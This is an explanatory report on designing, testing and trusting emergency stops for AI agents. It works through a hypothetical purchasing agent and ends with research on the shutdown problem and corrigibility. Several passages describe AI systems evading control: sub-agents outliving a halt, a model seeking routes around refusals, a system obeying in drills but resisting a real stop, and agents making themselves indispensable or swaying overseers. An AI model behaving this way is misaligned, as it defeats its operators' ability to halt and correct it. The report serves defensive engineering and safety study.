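A lease that only the agent program checks is no more dependable than the agent program. A fault could freeze the program's timer, a careless update could remove the check, and an attacker who controlled the program could skip it. Supervising software on cloud C would be better because it can kill a frozen program, but it can't stop a copy running elsewhere. Separate hardware is better protected from the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, which can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

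The check is most dependable in a component that every action has to pass through. AWS gives similar advice about data access, recommending that underlying services reject unauthorised requests "regardless of what the agent asks for" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*). If the bank itself refuses an expired token, the action fails even if the agent program still treats its lease as valid.

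The component also has to check the lease at every call. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old approvals to reach functions that should have needed a new check each time. A lease would fail in the same way if a program checked it in the morning and reused the answer all day.

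Old renewals could also keep the agent running after the office had gone silent, if a message queue held back several during a network fault and then delivered them one by one. Each renewal should therefore carry its time of issue and run from that time, and the enforcing component should discard any that arrive late. A delayed update caused similar damage in AWS's October 2025 outage.

### How long the lease should last

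A lease's behavior is determined by its length T, the interval r between renewals, and the longest time d that a single action can take. Each renewal resets the lease to its full length. If the last renewal happens at time zero, the lease expires at T. An action that began just before then may run for up to d longer, so the system's last action ends by T + d.

T and r also determine which network faults will halt a healthy system. The lease has T left just after a renewal and T − r left just before the next one is due. A break in the connection shorter than T − r therefore never halts the system, if the office retries as soon as the connection returns. A break longer than T always halts it. For a break of length b between these limits, the outcome depends on when the break begins. If it begins at a random point in the renewal cycle, the chance of a halt is (b − (T − r)) / r.

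If the lease lasts ten minutes, is renewed every two minutes, and each action takes at most 30 seconds, the agent's last action ends within 10 minutes 30 seconds of the last renewal. The agent keeps running through a seven-minute break in the connection, halts half the time in a nine-minute break, and always halts in an eleven-minute break.

A one-minute lease would expire before each renewal arrived if renewals came every two minutes, so it needs more frequent ones. The table uses 12 seconds, which keeps the ratio of r to T the same. The figures are for a hypothetical year in which the connection breaks 20 times for two minutes, three times for nine minutes and once for an hour. The agent places at most ten orders a minute.

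| | T = 10 min, r = 2 min | T = 1 min, r = 12 s |
|---|---|---|
| Last action ends, counted from the last renewal | By 10 min 30 s | By 1 min 30 s |
| Breaks that never halt the agent | Under 8 min | Under 48 s |
| Breaks that always halt the agent | Over 10 min | Over 1 min |
| Orders the agent can still start after the last renewal | Up to 100 | Up to 10 |
| Expected false halts in the invented year | 2.5 | 24 |

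The shorter lease prevents up to 90 unwanted orders in an emergency but causes about 21 more false halts a year. After each false halt, a person has to check the agent and restart it, because a system that restarts itself when the connection returns could also undo a deliberate stop.

An operator can avoid some of this trade-off by also sending an explicit stop command. The command halts the agent almost at once when the connection works, so the lease matters only when the command can't get through. The operator can also give different tools different leases. The furniture maker loses little if payments pause for an hour, so it could give payments a one-minute lease and price queries a ten-minute one.

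The bound T + d holds only if something limits d. The enforcing component can time out its own calls, but it can't limit how long a job runs in the background once a supplier's server has accepted it. For those jobs, d is whatever the supplier allows, which the furniture maker may not know.

### A gateway that the operator controls

The natural place to enforce the lease is a gateway. This is a proxy like the one Gartner recommends, except that it also carries the agent's tool calls, not just its model calls. To place an order, the agent sends the gateway a request with a short-lived token that identifies the agent. The gateway checks the token and the lease, compares the order with any spending limit, adds the supplier's password and forwards the request. It then writes the request and the reply to a log the agent can't change.

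A proxy can add the supplier's password to a request without exposing it to the agent program. Turner lists such proxies among the NCSC's recommendations. They also leave fewer credentials to revoke in a hurry, because an agent can't go on using a password it never had, even though the bank and the suppliers may be slow to cancel it.

If cloud C's control plane fails, the agent program may keep running there, but every call it makes goes to a gateway that blocks it. The gateway should therefore run outside cloud C. If it runs on a machine in the furniture maker's own office, someone can unplug it. A gateway at another cloud company would be less exposed to local power cuts, and the lease would still protect the furniture maker, because a gateway that loses contact with the office stops receiving renewals. The gateway must fail closed, which means blocking all calls when it can't confirm the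 lease. Two gateways can share the work as long as both need the same lease.

This works only if the agent has no way around the gateway. The furniture maker would set network rules on cloud C that block all connections except those to the gateway, and ask the bank to accept payment instructions only from the gateway. Rules set in advance should stay in force when C's control plane is down because, like the running program, they don't depend on it to keep working. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible. Its scale of network restrictions has four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running locally. An agent that buys from outside suppliers can't operate at the strictest level because it needs an external connection.

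The rules may still have gaps. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation. The gateway is also an obvious target for attackers because it holds every valuable credential. If company A ran the agent program as well as the model, some calls would begin on A's servers, and the furniture maker would need A to route them through the gateway.

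### Credentials, sub-agents and the speed of revocation

Each agent needs its own identity so that an operator can cut it off without disabling the others. The six agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Cloud companies have begun to sell agent identity services. AWS announced one at its 2026 conference that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

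Short token lifetimes alone don't ensure that sub-agents stop. Suppose each token lasts an hour and its holder can issue new one-hour tokens to others. The purchasing agent creates a sub-agent just before the manager cancels the parent's token. That sub-agent can work for an hour and create another just before its own token expires. Three generations of sub-agents could run for almost three hours, and without a limit on generations, they could continue indefinitely.

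An operator can prevent this by recording which token each new token came from and cancelling all the descendants together. As a backstop, no token should outlast the one it came from. The joint guidance includes part of this, recommending that any delegation an agent makes without approval have an expiry timer and a record of the chain of grants.

In existing services, cancelling a credential doesn't always cancel the credentials derived from it. OAuth, the standard behind many of these tokens, recommends but does not require that a server cancelling a long-lived token also cancel the access tokens issued under the same grant. At Google Cloud, deleting a key has not cancelled the short-lived tokens that a program had already obtained with it. To cancel those, an administrator had to disable the whole account.

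Documentation that the large companies had published by 2025 shows how long revocation can take:

- Google Cloud said that a change of permissions usually took effect within two minutes but could take seven or more.
- Microsoft's Entra issued access tokens that lasted 60 to 90 minutes by default. A feature that only some services supported could cut the delay after a revocation to about 15 minutes at most.
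- AWS allowed temporary sessions of up to 12 hours. An administrator couldn't recall them, but could add a rule refusing every session opened before a given moment, and that rule also took time to spread through AWS's systems.

A ten-minute lease at the operator's gateway compares well with most of these delays, and an explicit command to the gateway is faster still. The delays matter most for credentials the agent holds directly.

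The gateway can also keep the register of sub-agents. Whenever it issues a token, it records the sub-agent's name, its parent, the server it runs on, the token's expiry and the reference numbers of any jobs the sub-agent has started elsewhere. A sub-agent outside the register has no token and so can't use any tool behind the gateway. The six agencies recommend that operators keep such a register and periodically compare it with the agents that are actually running. The comparison matters because an unregistered sub-agent could still use up computing time or find a route that the network rules missed.

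### An order for halting the purchasing agent

The manager who finds the agent buying ten times too much timber could halt its parts in the following order.

1. **Block restarts and new credentials.** An employee sets the required number of copies on cloud C to zero, disables the Monday timer and tells the gateway to issue no more tokens. Otherwise the supervising software or a sub-agent could undo the later steps as fast as people complete them.
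2. **Close the tools.** The gateway refuses orders, payments and email. This ends new effects on the outside world, including those of requests that the model has already made. The manager keeps her own logins at the bank and the suppliers, because she needs them to cancel the €18,000 payment before four o'clock.
3. **Close access to both models.** Closing model access before the tools would have left the program free to carry out output it already had. With the tools closed, the remaining risk is that a model looks for a way around the refusals, and this step removes it. The gateway must refuse A and B together, or the program will switch from one to the other.
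4. **Stop the program and its sub-agents.** By now they can do little harm, so an employee has time to copy their working memory, which may include job reference numbers that appear nowhere else. The register shows which servers to check.
5. **Preserve storage.** The employee freezes the queue and the agent's memory at company D and copies the logs. Freezing them earlier could prevent the program from recording how its last action ended. That would make it harder to tell whether the supplier had received the order for 40 pallets.

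With a gateway, a single command can carry out the second and third steps and part of the first. The order matters more when people have to do everything by hand. If blocking restarts takes three minutes, the agent can place 30 more orders in that time, so an employee without a gateway should probably close the ordering and payment tools first, then block restarts. A failed step shouldn't delay the others. If C's control plane rejects the command to set the copies to zero, the employee can still close the tools, and the closed gateway will block any new copy.

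One commercial version of this approach is the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. Axios says it targets the resources agents need to operate. The joint guidance does not propose an order for halting an agent's parts.

### When an abrupt halt does harm

Cutting off an agent in the middle of a task can leave things worse than letting it finish. If the purchasing agent has cancelled an old timber order and hasn't yet placed its replacement, an immediate halt leaves the factory with no timber on the way. Engineers met this problem with machines long ago. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

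| Category | On a machine | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power from the moving parts at once | The gateway refuses every call immediately |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power, then remove the power | The gateway lets the current order finish or cancels it, then refuses every call |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | The agent pauses, with its permissions still valid |

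The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the same rule makes sense for agents. A pause that leaves the credentials working depends on the agent program staying paused, so it suits a quick check of the stock file better than an emergency.

A process plant's safety system may work in stages, shutting down first the unit that has gone wrong, then a section, then the whole site, and releasing pressure along the way. The plant's engineers also choose the position each valve takes if it loses its signal. A fuel valve normally closes, while a cooling-water valve may have to open. A plant's safe state is therefore a particular combination of settings, and some equipment has to keep running to maintain it.

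An operator can define an agent's safe state similarly, by deciding for each kind of action whether to finish it, cancel it or hand it to a person. For the furniture maker, a replacement order that belongs with a cancellation should go through, a payment that has not left the gateway should wait for an employee, and price queries can end. In Perez's desalination scenario, the safe state would need an ordinary controller to restore a fixed share of electricity to the plants.

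The system must be able to reach the safe state without the model, because the model may be what failed. The gateway can hold a short list of permitted closing actions and accept nothing else once the lease has expired. If it allows extra time g to start them, the system's last action ends by T + g + d. With a ten-minute lease, two minutes to start closing actions and a d of 30 seconds, the limit is 12 minutes 30 seconds. The operator should also be able to skip the closing actions, in case they are causing the damage.

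These examples weaken the objection to abrupt halts but don't remove it. Where a process can't reach a safe state within a few minutes, as in the desalination scenario, a lease that expires during a network fault could cause an accident. In such cases, the operator has to provide an ordinary controller or trained staff who can take over, or keep the agent out of that job.

### Whether an emergency stop should come last

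Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued in a November 2026 blog post that companies should rely mainly on careful engineering and keep the emergency stop for last. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, quotes his comparison with a car, whose brakes, steering and suspension work together to protect the driver, with the emergency brake as a last resort. Garman wants agents to have at most the permissions of the person operating them, and often far fewer. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports that he also compared AI models to water finding a crack in a foundation, because they push towards their objectives through any gap in the boundaries.

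Much of this supports the design described here. The gateway that limits what the agent can do every day can also halt it, because the agent's actions already pass through that one place. A spending limit might also have blocked the timber order before anyone had to stop the agent. AWS says on its security blog that limiting permissions matters at least as much for agents as for traditional systems, because agents act at greater scale and speed than people.

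Limited permissions cannot replace a stop. The purchasing agent was allowed to buy timber but misjudged how much the factory needed. A limit high enough for a busy month would also let through many bad orders in a quiet one. Garman's comparison also shows how an emergency stop should work. A car's emergency brake can hold the car when the main brakes fail, and an agent's stop must likewise work when the other controls fail. Even if an operator seldom uses the stop, it has to decide before the agent starts work where calls pass and who holds the credentials. AWS sells many of the controls that Garman recommends, although that doesn't make the advice wrong.

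### What the security agencies advise

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice is close to the design above. The NCSC calls for giving each agent a distinct identity, keeping credential lifetimes as short as is workable and, where possible, separating the agent program from its supporting infrastructure and from the model service. Its central demand, as quoted by Turner, is that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that this may take more than stopping the AI process, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the link to the model.

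The joint guidance of May 2026, which the NCSC co-wrote, is broader and covers the halt itself in less detail. It recommends ways to interrupt an agent during a task, and a central point that checks identity and permission for each request, which is much of what the gateway does. Its time limits on delegated permissions are the closest it comes to a lease, but they don't require the operator to keep renewing an agent's permission to run.

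The guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, but it also recommends failover and partial operation when some functions fail. Both are sensible for ordinary faults. The agencies don't explain which should prevail when the failed function is the permission check. For a dependable stop, the agent has to halt if that check fails.

The guidance also describes a scenario much like the furniture maker's, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions carry the agent's own identity. A gateway would have forwarded those payments too, as long as they stayed within its limits. A stop is useful only once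 someone notices a problem and has the authority to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC asks organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it.

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval for high-impact actions. Following that advice, the furniture maker could let its agent compare prices and prepare invoices for payment, but a buyer would approve each large order and send the money.

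## How can an operator know that the stop will work?

A stop can break months before anyone needs it. The furniture maker's gateway handles orders all day, so people notice a fault in ordering within minutes, but a fault in its stop command stays hidden until the purchasing manager tries to use it. The systems that shut down process plants have the same problem. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains in its teaching notes that such a system is often passive until something goes wrong, so its failures can remain hidden until a real emergency or a test.

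An AI agent's stop path can break even if the operator changes nothing, because much of it belongs to other companies. Company D may rename the command that freezes a queue. Cloud C may change its restart rules so that a halted program comes back in a second region. The password for the emergency administrator account may expire. None of these changes would interrupt the agent's buying, so nobody at the furniture maker would have a reason to check the stop path. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the method for listing tasks, which would have broken any stop procedure that relied on that list.

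The people in the stop path can also fail. Perez recounts an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. An employee who has never halted the purchasing agent might also hesitate to do so.

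### A stand-down drill for the purchasing agent

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" for organisations considering AI agents. The organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. Under the proposal, the agent should get no system access until the organisation is sure of this. The drill should also cover agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several do together. The article cites the July incident at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

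The furniture maker would first run the drill on test accounts, then repeat it with live work. It should do the live drill on a busy morning, because an idle agent has no requests in progress and could pass a drill that a working agent would fail. Suppose the agent is placing orders while three sub-agents compare prices. The staff have capped the orders at small amounts that the suppliers have agreed to cancel, and two buyers are ready to take over by phone. An employee has also sent a labelled test request to each outside service and noted the time it recorded, because a clock that runs thirty seconds slow would distort the results.

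The manager then gives the order without warning the colleagues who have to carry it out. She uses the phone numbers and passwords she would use in an emergency, and an observer starts timing when she decides. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, argues that a test should cover the whole response, from detecting the problem to confirming that the intervention worked.

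Next, the staff look up the agent's last action at each outside service and compare the gateway's log with the service's own. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Service | Last action in the gateway's log | Last action in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4 seconds after the order | 4 seconds |
| First supplier's portal | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Mail provider | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
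| Second supplier's quote system | 3 seconds | 9 minutes |

According to its log, the gateway halted everything within six seconds. But the second supplier's server had accepted a background job and kept working on it for nine minutes. The average across the four services' logs is a little over two minutes, which would be misleading to report. Eurasia Review warns that an average should never hide an occasional delay that exceeds a critical deadline. The furniture maker should record nine minutes and ask the supplier whether it can shorten the job.

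An action in the bank's log with no match in the gateway's log would be more worrying. Either the agent has a route around the gateway or some other program holds a working credential. That credential could be left over from an old pilot. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), organisations have paused, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of their AI agent pilots, and many of those pilots left live credentials behind.

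The staff also need to search for work that survived the stop. They compare the gateway's register with the programs running on cloud C, read the queue at company D, and check the status of every background job whose reference number they hold. An employee then tries each credential the agent held, immediately and again after an hour, and confirms that every service refuses it. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly asks companies how long it would take to rotate every credential, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper".

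Confirming that nothing restarts takes longer, because the staff have to keep watching until the slowest timer has gone off. Cloud C's supervising software would start a new copy within a minute or so, but the reordering job runs only on Mondays at six. If the drill takes place on a Tuesday, an employee can trigger that job by hand to see whether it starts. The employee should also start a copy of the agent program and confirm that the gateway refuses its requests.

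A second round should test the stop with cloud C out of reach. The staff block the office's connection to C and stop renewing the lease, without sending a stop command. The last action at every outside service should then fall within the time limit set by the lease and the longest action.

### Conditions for restarting

Before the drill, when nobody is in a hurry to get back to work, the furniture maker should write down the conditions for restarting the agent. After a real stop, someone would have to find the cause, correct the stock figure in the agent's memory, and approve or delete each waiting job. The agent would get new credentials, and a named manager would authorise the restart. After a drill there may be no fault to repair, but an unexplained entry in any log should still block the restart.

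The agent can then return in stages, starting with price queries, then small orders, and finally payments. Eurasia Review points out that restarting a process does not show that anyone understands it or has contained it. A slow return gives staff a chance to notice any remaining fault while the agent can do little damage.

Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about when a system may resume. He contrasts them with the return of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after a US government order. A method of bypassing the model's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked this method, then restored access in stages. Anyone who knew the method could test whether the classifier stopped it. OpenAI set a looser condition when it paused training of its latest models that September. Business Day's *Agents acting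 beyond orders prompts OpenAI to pause models* (2026) quotes its statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. An outsider can't check whether a company has met a condition like that, and the company's own employees may disagree about it. An operator would do better to set conditions for resuming that it can test.

### How often to test

Engineers estimate how reliable an industrial shutdown system is from λ, the rate at which hidden failures occur, and T, the time between tests. If λT is small, the chance that the system fails at some point between two tests is about λT. A failure at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the average chance that the stop fails when someone needs it is about λT/2.

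Suppose the furniture maker's stop path has one hidden failure every ten years on average, so λ = 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the chance that the stop will fail when needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5 per cent. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from finding failures sooner, because the equipment is the same in both cases.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to repair a failed stop. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the fuller formulas from the international standard IEC 61508, which include it. If the agent keeps running for two weeks while someone fixes the stop, this adds 0.1 × 2/52, or about 0.4 percentage points, roughly doubling the figure for monthly tests. The furniture maker can avoid the extra risk by keeping the agent halted until the repair is finished.

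The basic formula also assumes that a test reveals every failure. Complete tests are expensive, and *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that plant operators sometimes find them unacceptable because they can mean cutting the power or stopping the flow. Many plants therefore move an emergency valve only part of the way in routine tests. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it closes fully. A complete test of stopping AI agents could similarly interrupt any critical services that depend on them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT staff to list all their agents and divide them into small groups. An operator could then run the drill on one group at a time.

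A partial test leaves some failures hidden for much longer. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for this, in which C is the share of failures that the routine test can find and L is the system's lifetime:

Chance of failure = CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

Suppose the monthly drill closes the gateway but never cuts the connection to cloud C, and so finds 80 per cent of possible failures. Over five years, the failures it can find contribute 0.3 per cent and those it can't contribute 5 per cent. The total, 5.3 per cent, is slightly worse than the total from one complete test a year. Adding a complete drill once a year reduces L to one year and the total to about 1.3 per cent.

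### Two stop paths and the failures they share

A second stop path ought to help a great deal, because the agent becomes unstoppable only if both paths fail. If they fail independently, the chance that both are broken at a time t after the last test is about (λt)². The average over the whole interval T between tests is (λT)²/3, or 0.3 per cent with yearly tests. This is slightly higher than the 0.25 per cent given by squaring the 5 per cent average for one path, because the chance of being broken peaks for both paths at the same time, just before the next test.

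But some events disable both paths. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide these into shocks, which cause failures at the same moment, and stresses such as heat or vibration, which cause them over a period. For the furniture maker, an outage at cloud C would be a shock, while the gradual departure of every employee who knew the stop procedure would be closer to a stress.

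Engineers call the share of failures that hits both paths β. exida, a functional safety company, splits the calculation into a part for the redundant paths and a part for shared failures, which behave like failures of a single path:

Chance of failure = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With yearly tests and β = 10 per cent, the redundant part is (0.9 × 0.1)²/3, or 0.27 per cent, and the shared part is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2, or 0.5 per cent. The total is about 0.8 per cent. Shared failures account for almost two-thirds of this risk, although only one failure in ten affects both paths.

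| Arrangement, with λ = 0.1 a year | Chance that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One path, tested yearly | 5% |
| One path, tested monthly | 0.4% |
| Two paths, tested yearly, nothing shared | 0.3% |
| Two paths, tested yearly, β = 10% | 0.8% |
| Two paths, tested yearly, β = 50% | 2.6% |
| Two paths, tested monthly, β = 10% | 0.04% |

A second path through the same provider therefore adds less protection than it seems to. For cloud C's web console and command-line tool, which share a control plane, β could easily be 50 per cent or more. Switching off the gateway in the office and asking the bank to refuse the agent's credential have much less in common. If the furniture maker has to choose, testing one path monthly is better than building a second with β = 10 per cent and testing both once a year.

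If the manager required both paths to agree before anything halts, a mistake on one path wouldn't interrupt the buying, but a failure of either path would defeat the stop. With yearly tests and β = 10 per cent, exida's formula for that arrangement gives about a 9.5 per cent chance that the stop fails, nearly twice the figure for one path.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

An operator can use these figures to compare designs but shouldn't put much confidence in any particular percentage. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes that every path has the same constant failure rate and that there is no more than one demand a year. A constant rate may be reasonable for a valve, but software doesn't wear out, and it usually breaks because someone changed something or a credential expired. If company D changes its interface the day after a monthly drill and this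 breaks the stop, the stop stays broken for almost a month. The furniture maker should therefore also run a drill after every change it knows about. Eurasia Review lists a new model, an added tool, an expanded permission and a change in delegation as reasons to reassess a system.

The value of λ is a guess too. Engineers in industry can draw on records of similar equipment. For example, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its values of β on operating experience in the petroleum industry. The furniture maker has one stop path and almost no history. It would need about 30 years of drills without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 0.1 a year.

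The formulas also assume that the need to stop the system is unrelated to whether the stop path is working. A cloud outage can affect both, so the stop may be much more likely to fail when it is needed than on average.

The calculation would not hold for a system that acts against the stop. Unlike a valve, a capable AI system might deliberately comply in every drill and resist only a real order. It might also look for a weakness that both stop paths share, and exploiting it would push β towards 100 per cent during a real stop. Researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios. Finding out whether current models obey a stop order requires testing the models themselves.

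A drill can show whether the stop depends on the model's cooperation. An employee could replace the model with a script that has the agent's permissions, ignores the order to stop and tries every way to keep running that the staff can think of, including old tokens, a second model and newly rented servers. If every attempt fails, the stop works against those methods, although a more capable system might find others.

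### How ready organisations are

Surveys suggest that most organisations would take hours to stop an agent. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed 306 security executives in six countries. Twenty-six per cent could revoke an agent's access within minutes, 55 per cent said they would need hours, and 5 per cent couldn't identify or stop a rogue AI system at all. In Cequence's survey, 32 per cent could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* adds that 8 per cent would catch such an action only in a scheduled review. A report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that detection and response took five hours or longer at 58 per cent of organisations. At ten orders a minute, the purchasing agent could place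 3,000 orders in five hours.

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 6 per cent of the 900 technology leaders surveyed in the United States and Britain said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The gap between this and Okta's 26 per cent within minutes is too large to attribute to chance. The surveys reached people in different jobs and countries and may have worded the question differently.

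All four sponsors benefit commercially if customers feel unprepared. Okta sells identity products, Cequence sells protection for applications and agents, Gravitee sells agent management, and Zenity, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance report, sells security for AI agents. The answers are also respondents' estimates rather than results from timed drills, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In Cequence's survey, 94 per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent limited agents to the access they needed.

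The need for a stop is apparently not rare. In Gravitee's survey, 58 per cent of respondents had had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, and 17 per cent changed nothing afterwards. Only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, so most would struggle to compare logs as a drill requires.

Operators also depend on the stop functions in the products they buy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents had no documented stop, even though they run autonomously. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test the agents, so some of the documented stops may not work, and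 some of these four may have an undocumented stop.

The index also found that almost all the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. An operator might buy an agent from one company and software to monitor it from another without realizing that both depend on the same model provider and would stop working if that provider had an outage.

Some of the business platforms in the index let customers stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment, but not stop a single agent. A company on such a platform would have to interrupt all its other automated work to run a drill on its purchasing agent, which gives it a strong reason to put the drill off.

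## Why might an AI system resist its off-switch or let it fail?

An AI agent that plans ahead might achieve more of its goal if nobody can stop it, which would give it a reason to interfere with its off-switch or to leave a broken one alone. Industrial engineers, by contrast, treat a failed stop as an accident, because a valve gains nothing by staying open. Researchers who study this problem use words such as "want" and "prefer" for software. Thornley (2024) says in *The shutdown problem* that readers who object can take such words to mean only that a system acts as if it wanted something.

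### Why most goals favour staying on

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot whose designers have given it no wish to survive. But it can't win games while it is off, so if it always picks the action that leads to the most wins, it will avoid being switched off when it can. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For similar reasons, the robot will try to copy itself to other machines and gather resources. Omohundro called these behaviours "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

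The purchasing agent's goal is to keep the factory supplied cheaply. It can't buy anything while it is halted, so any plan that makes a halt less likely scores a little higher. This incentive affects its behaviour only if it chooses actions by their expected results, takes into account that people can stop it, and can influence whether they do. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about being shut down and no way to prevent it, so only people determine whether it shuts down.

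*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) extends the argument to agents with benevolent goals. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake, the possibility of an override can only hinder that goal. An agent that valued human welfare would have no reason to kill anyone, but it could, without harming anyone, make people less likely to use the override. The purchasing agent might, for example, become so convenient that the manager hesitates to halt it. In Clark's account, whether an agent complies, makes itself indispensable or influences its overseers depends on how much each option would hinder its goal.

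### What a corrigible system would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct or stop it as it changes, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

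When a system runs on other companies' machines, it matters most that the agent repairs broken safeguards and that any new agents it creates are corrigible. An honest, obedient agent could still leave the furniture maker unable to stop it. If the agent sees in a log that the emergency administrator's password has expired, obedience alone doesn't require it to do anything. A corrigible agent would tell the manager. She would probably prefer that it report the problem rather than fix it, because an agent that can fix the stop path can also alter it.

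A parent agent could halt on command while a sub-agent on another server keeps placing orders. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this in its mathematical model by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown, which happens only once any sub-agents have stopped too.

Soares and colleagues then looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would make an agent that maximises its expected score corrigible. The function should make the agent shut down on command, give it no reason to prevent the command, give it no reason to cause the command, make it build only sub-agents that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise let it pursue its normal goal. These five requirements do not include repairing the shutdown mechanism if it breaks.

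The obvious method is to give the agent its normal score if nobody presses the button, and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. The shutdown score is hard to set. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from a normal run and estimates a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. It can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent by diverting effort that would otherwise earn it 1 point.

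| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The best choice in each row is in bold. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will use resources to prevent people from pressing the off-switch. If it scores too high, the agent will use resources to get the switch pressed, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm so that people shut it down. Equal scores remove both incentives, but the agent's prospects change as it works, so scores set equal at the start won't stay equal. The paper examines a correction that keeps them equal automatically. An agent with this correction won't give up anything, however small, to ensure that the new agents it builds obey a shutdown command, so it would start a sub-agent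 on the cheapest server even if nobody could shut the sub-agent down there.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts instead with an agent that is unsure what people want. A robot considering an action can take it without consulting the human, propose it and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows whether the action is good.

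Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large timber order. It believes that the order will gain the furniture maker €10,000 with probability 0.8 and lose it €20,000 with probability 0.2. In thousands of euros, acting at once is worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a manager who knows which case it is, she allows the good order and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth:

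0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The agent does better with a working off-switch because the manager's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the agent than its other options. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

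Real managers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in both cases, waiting is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

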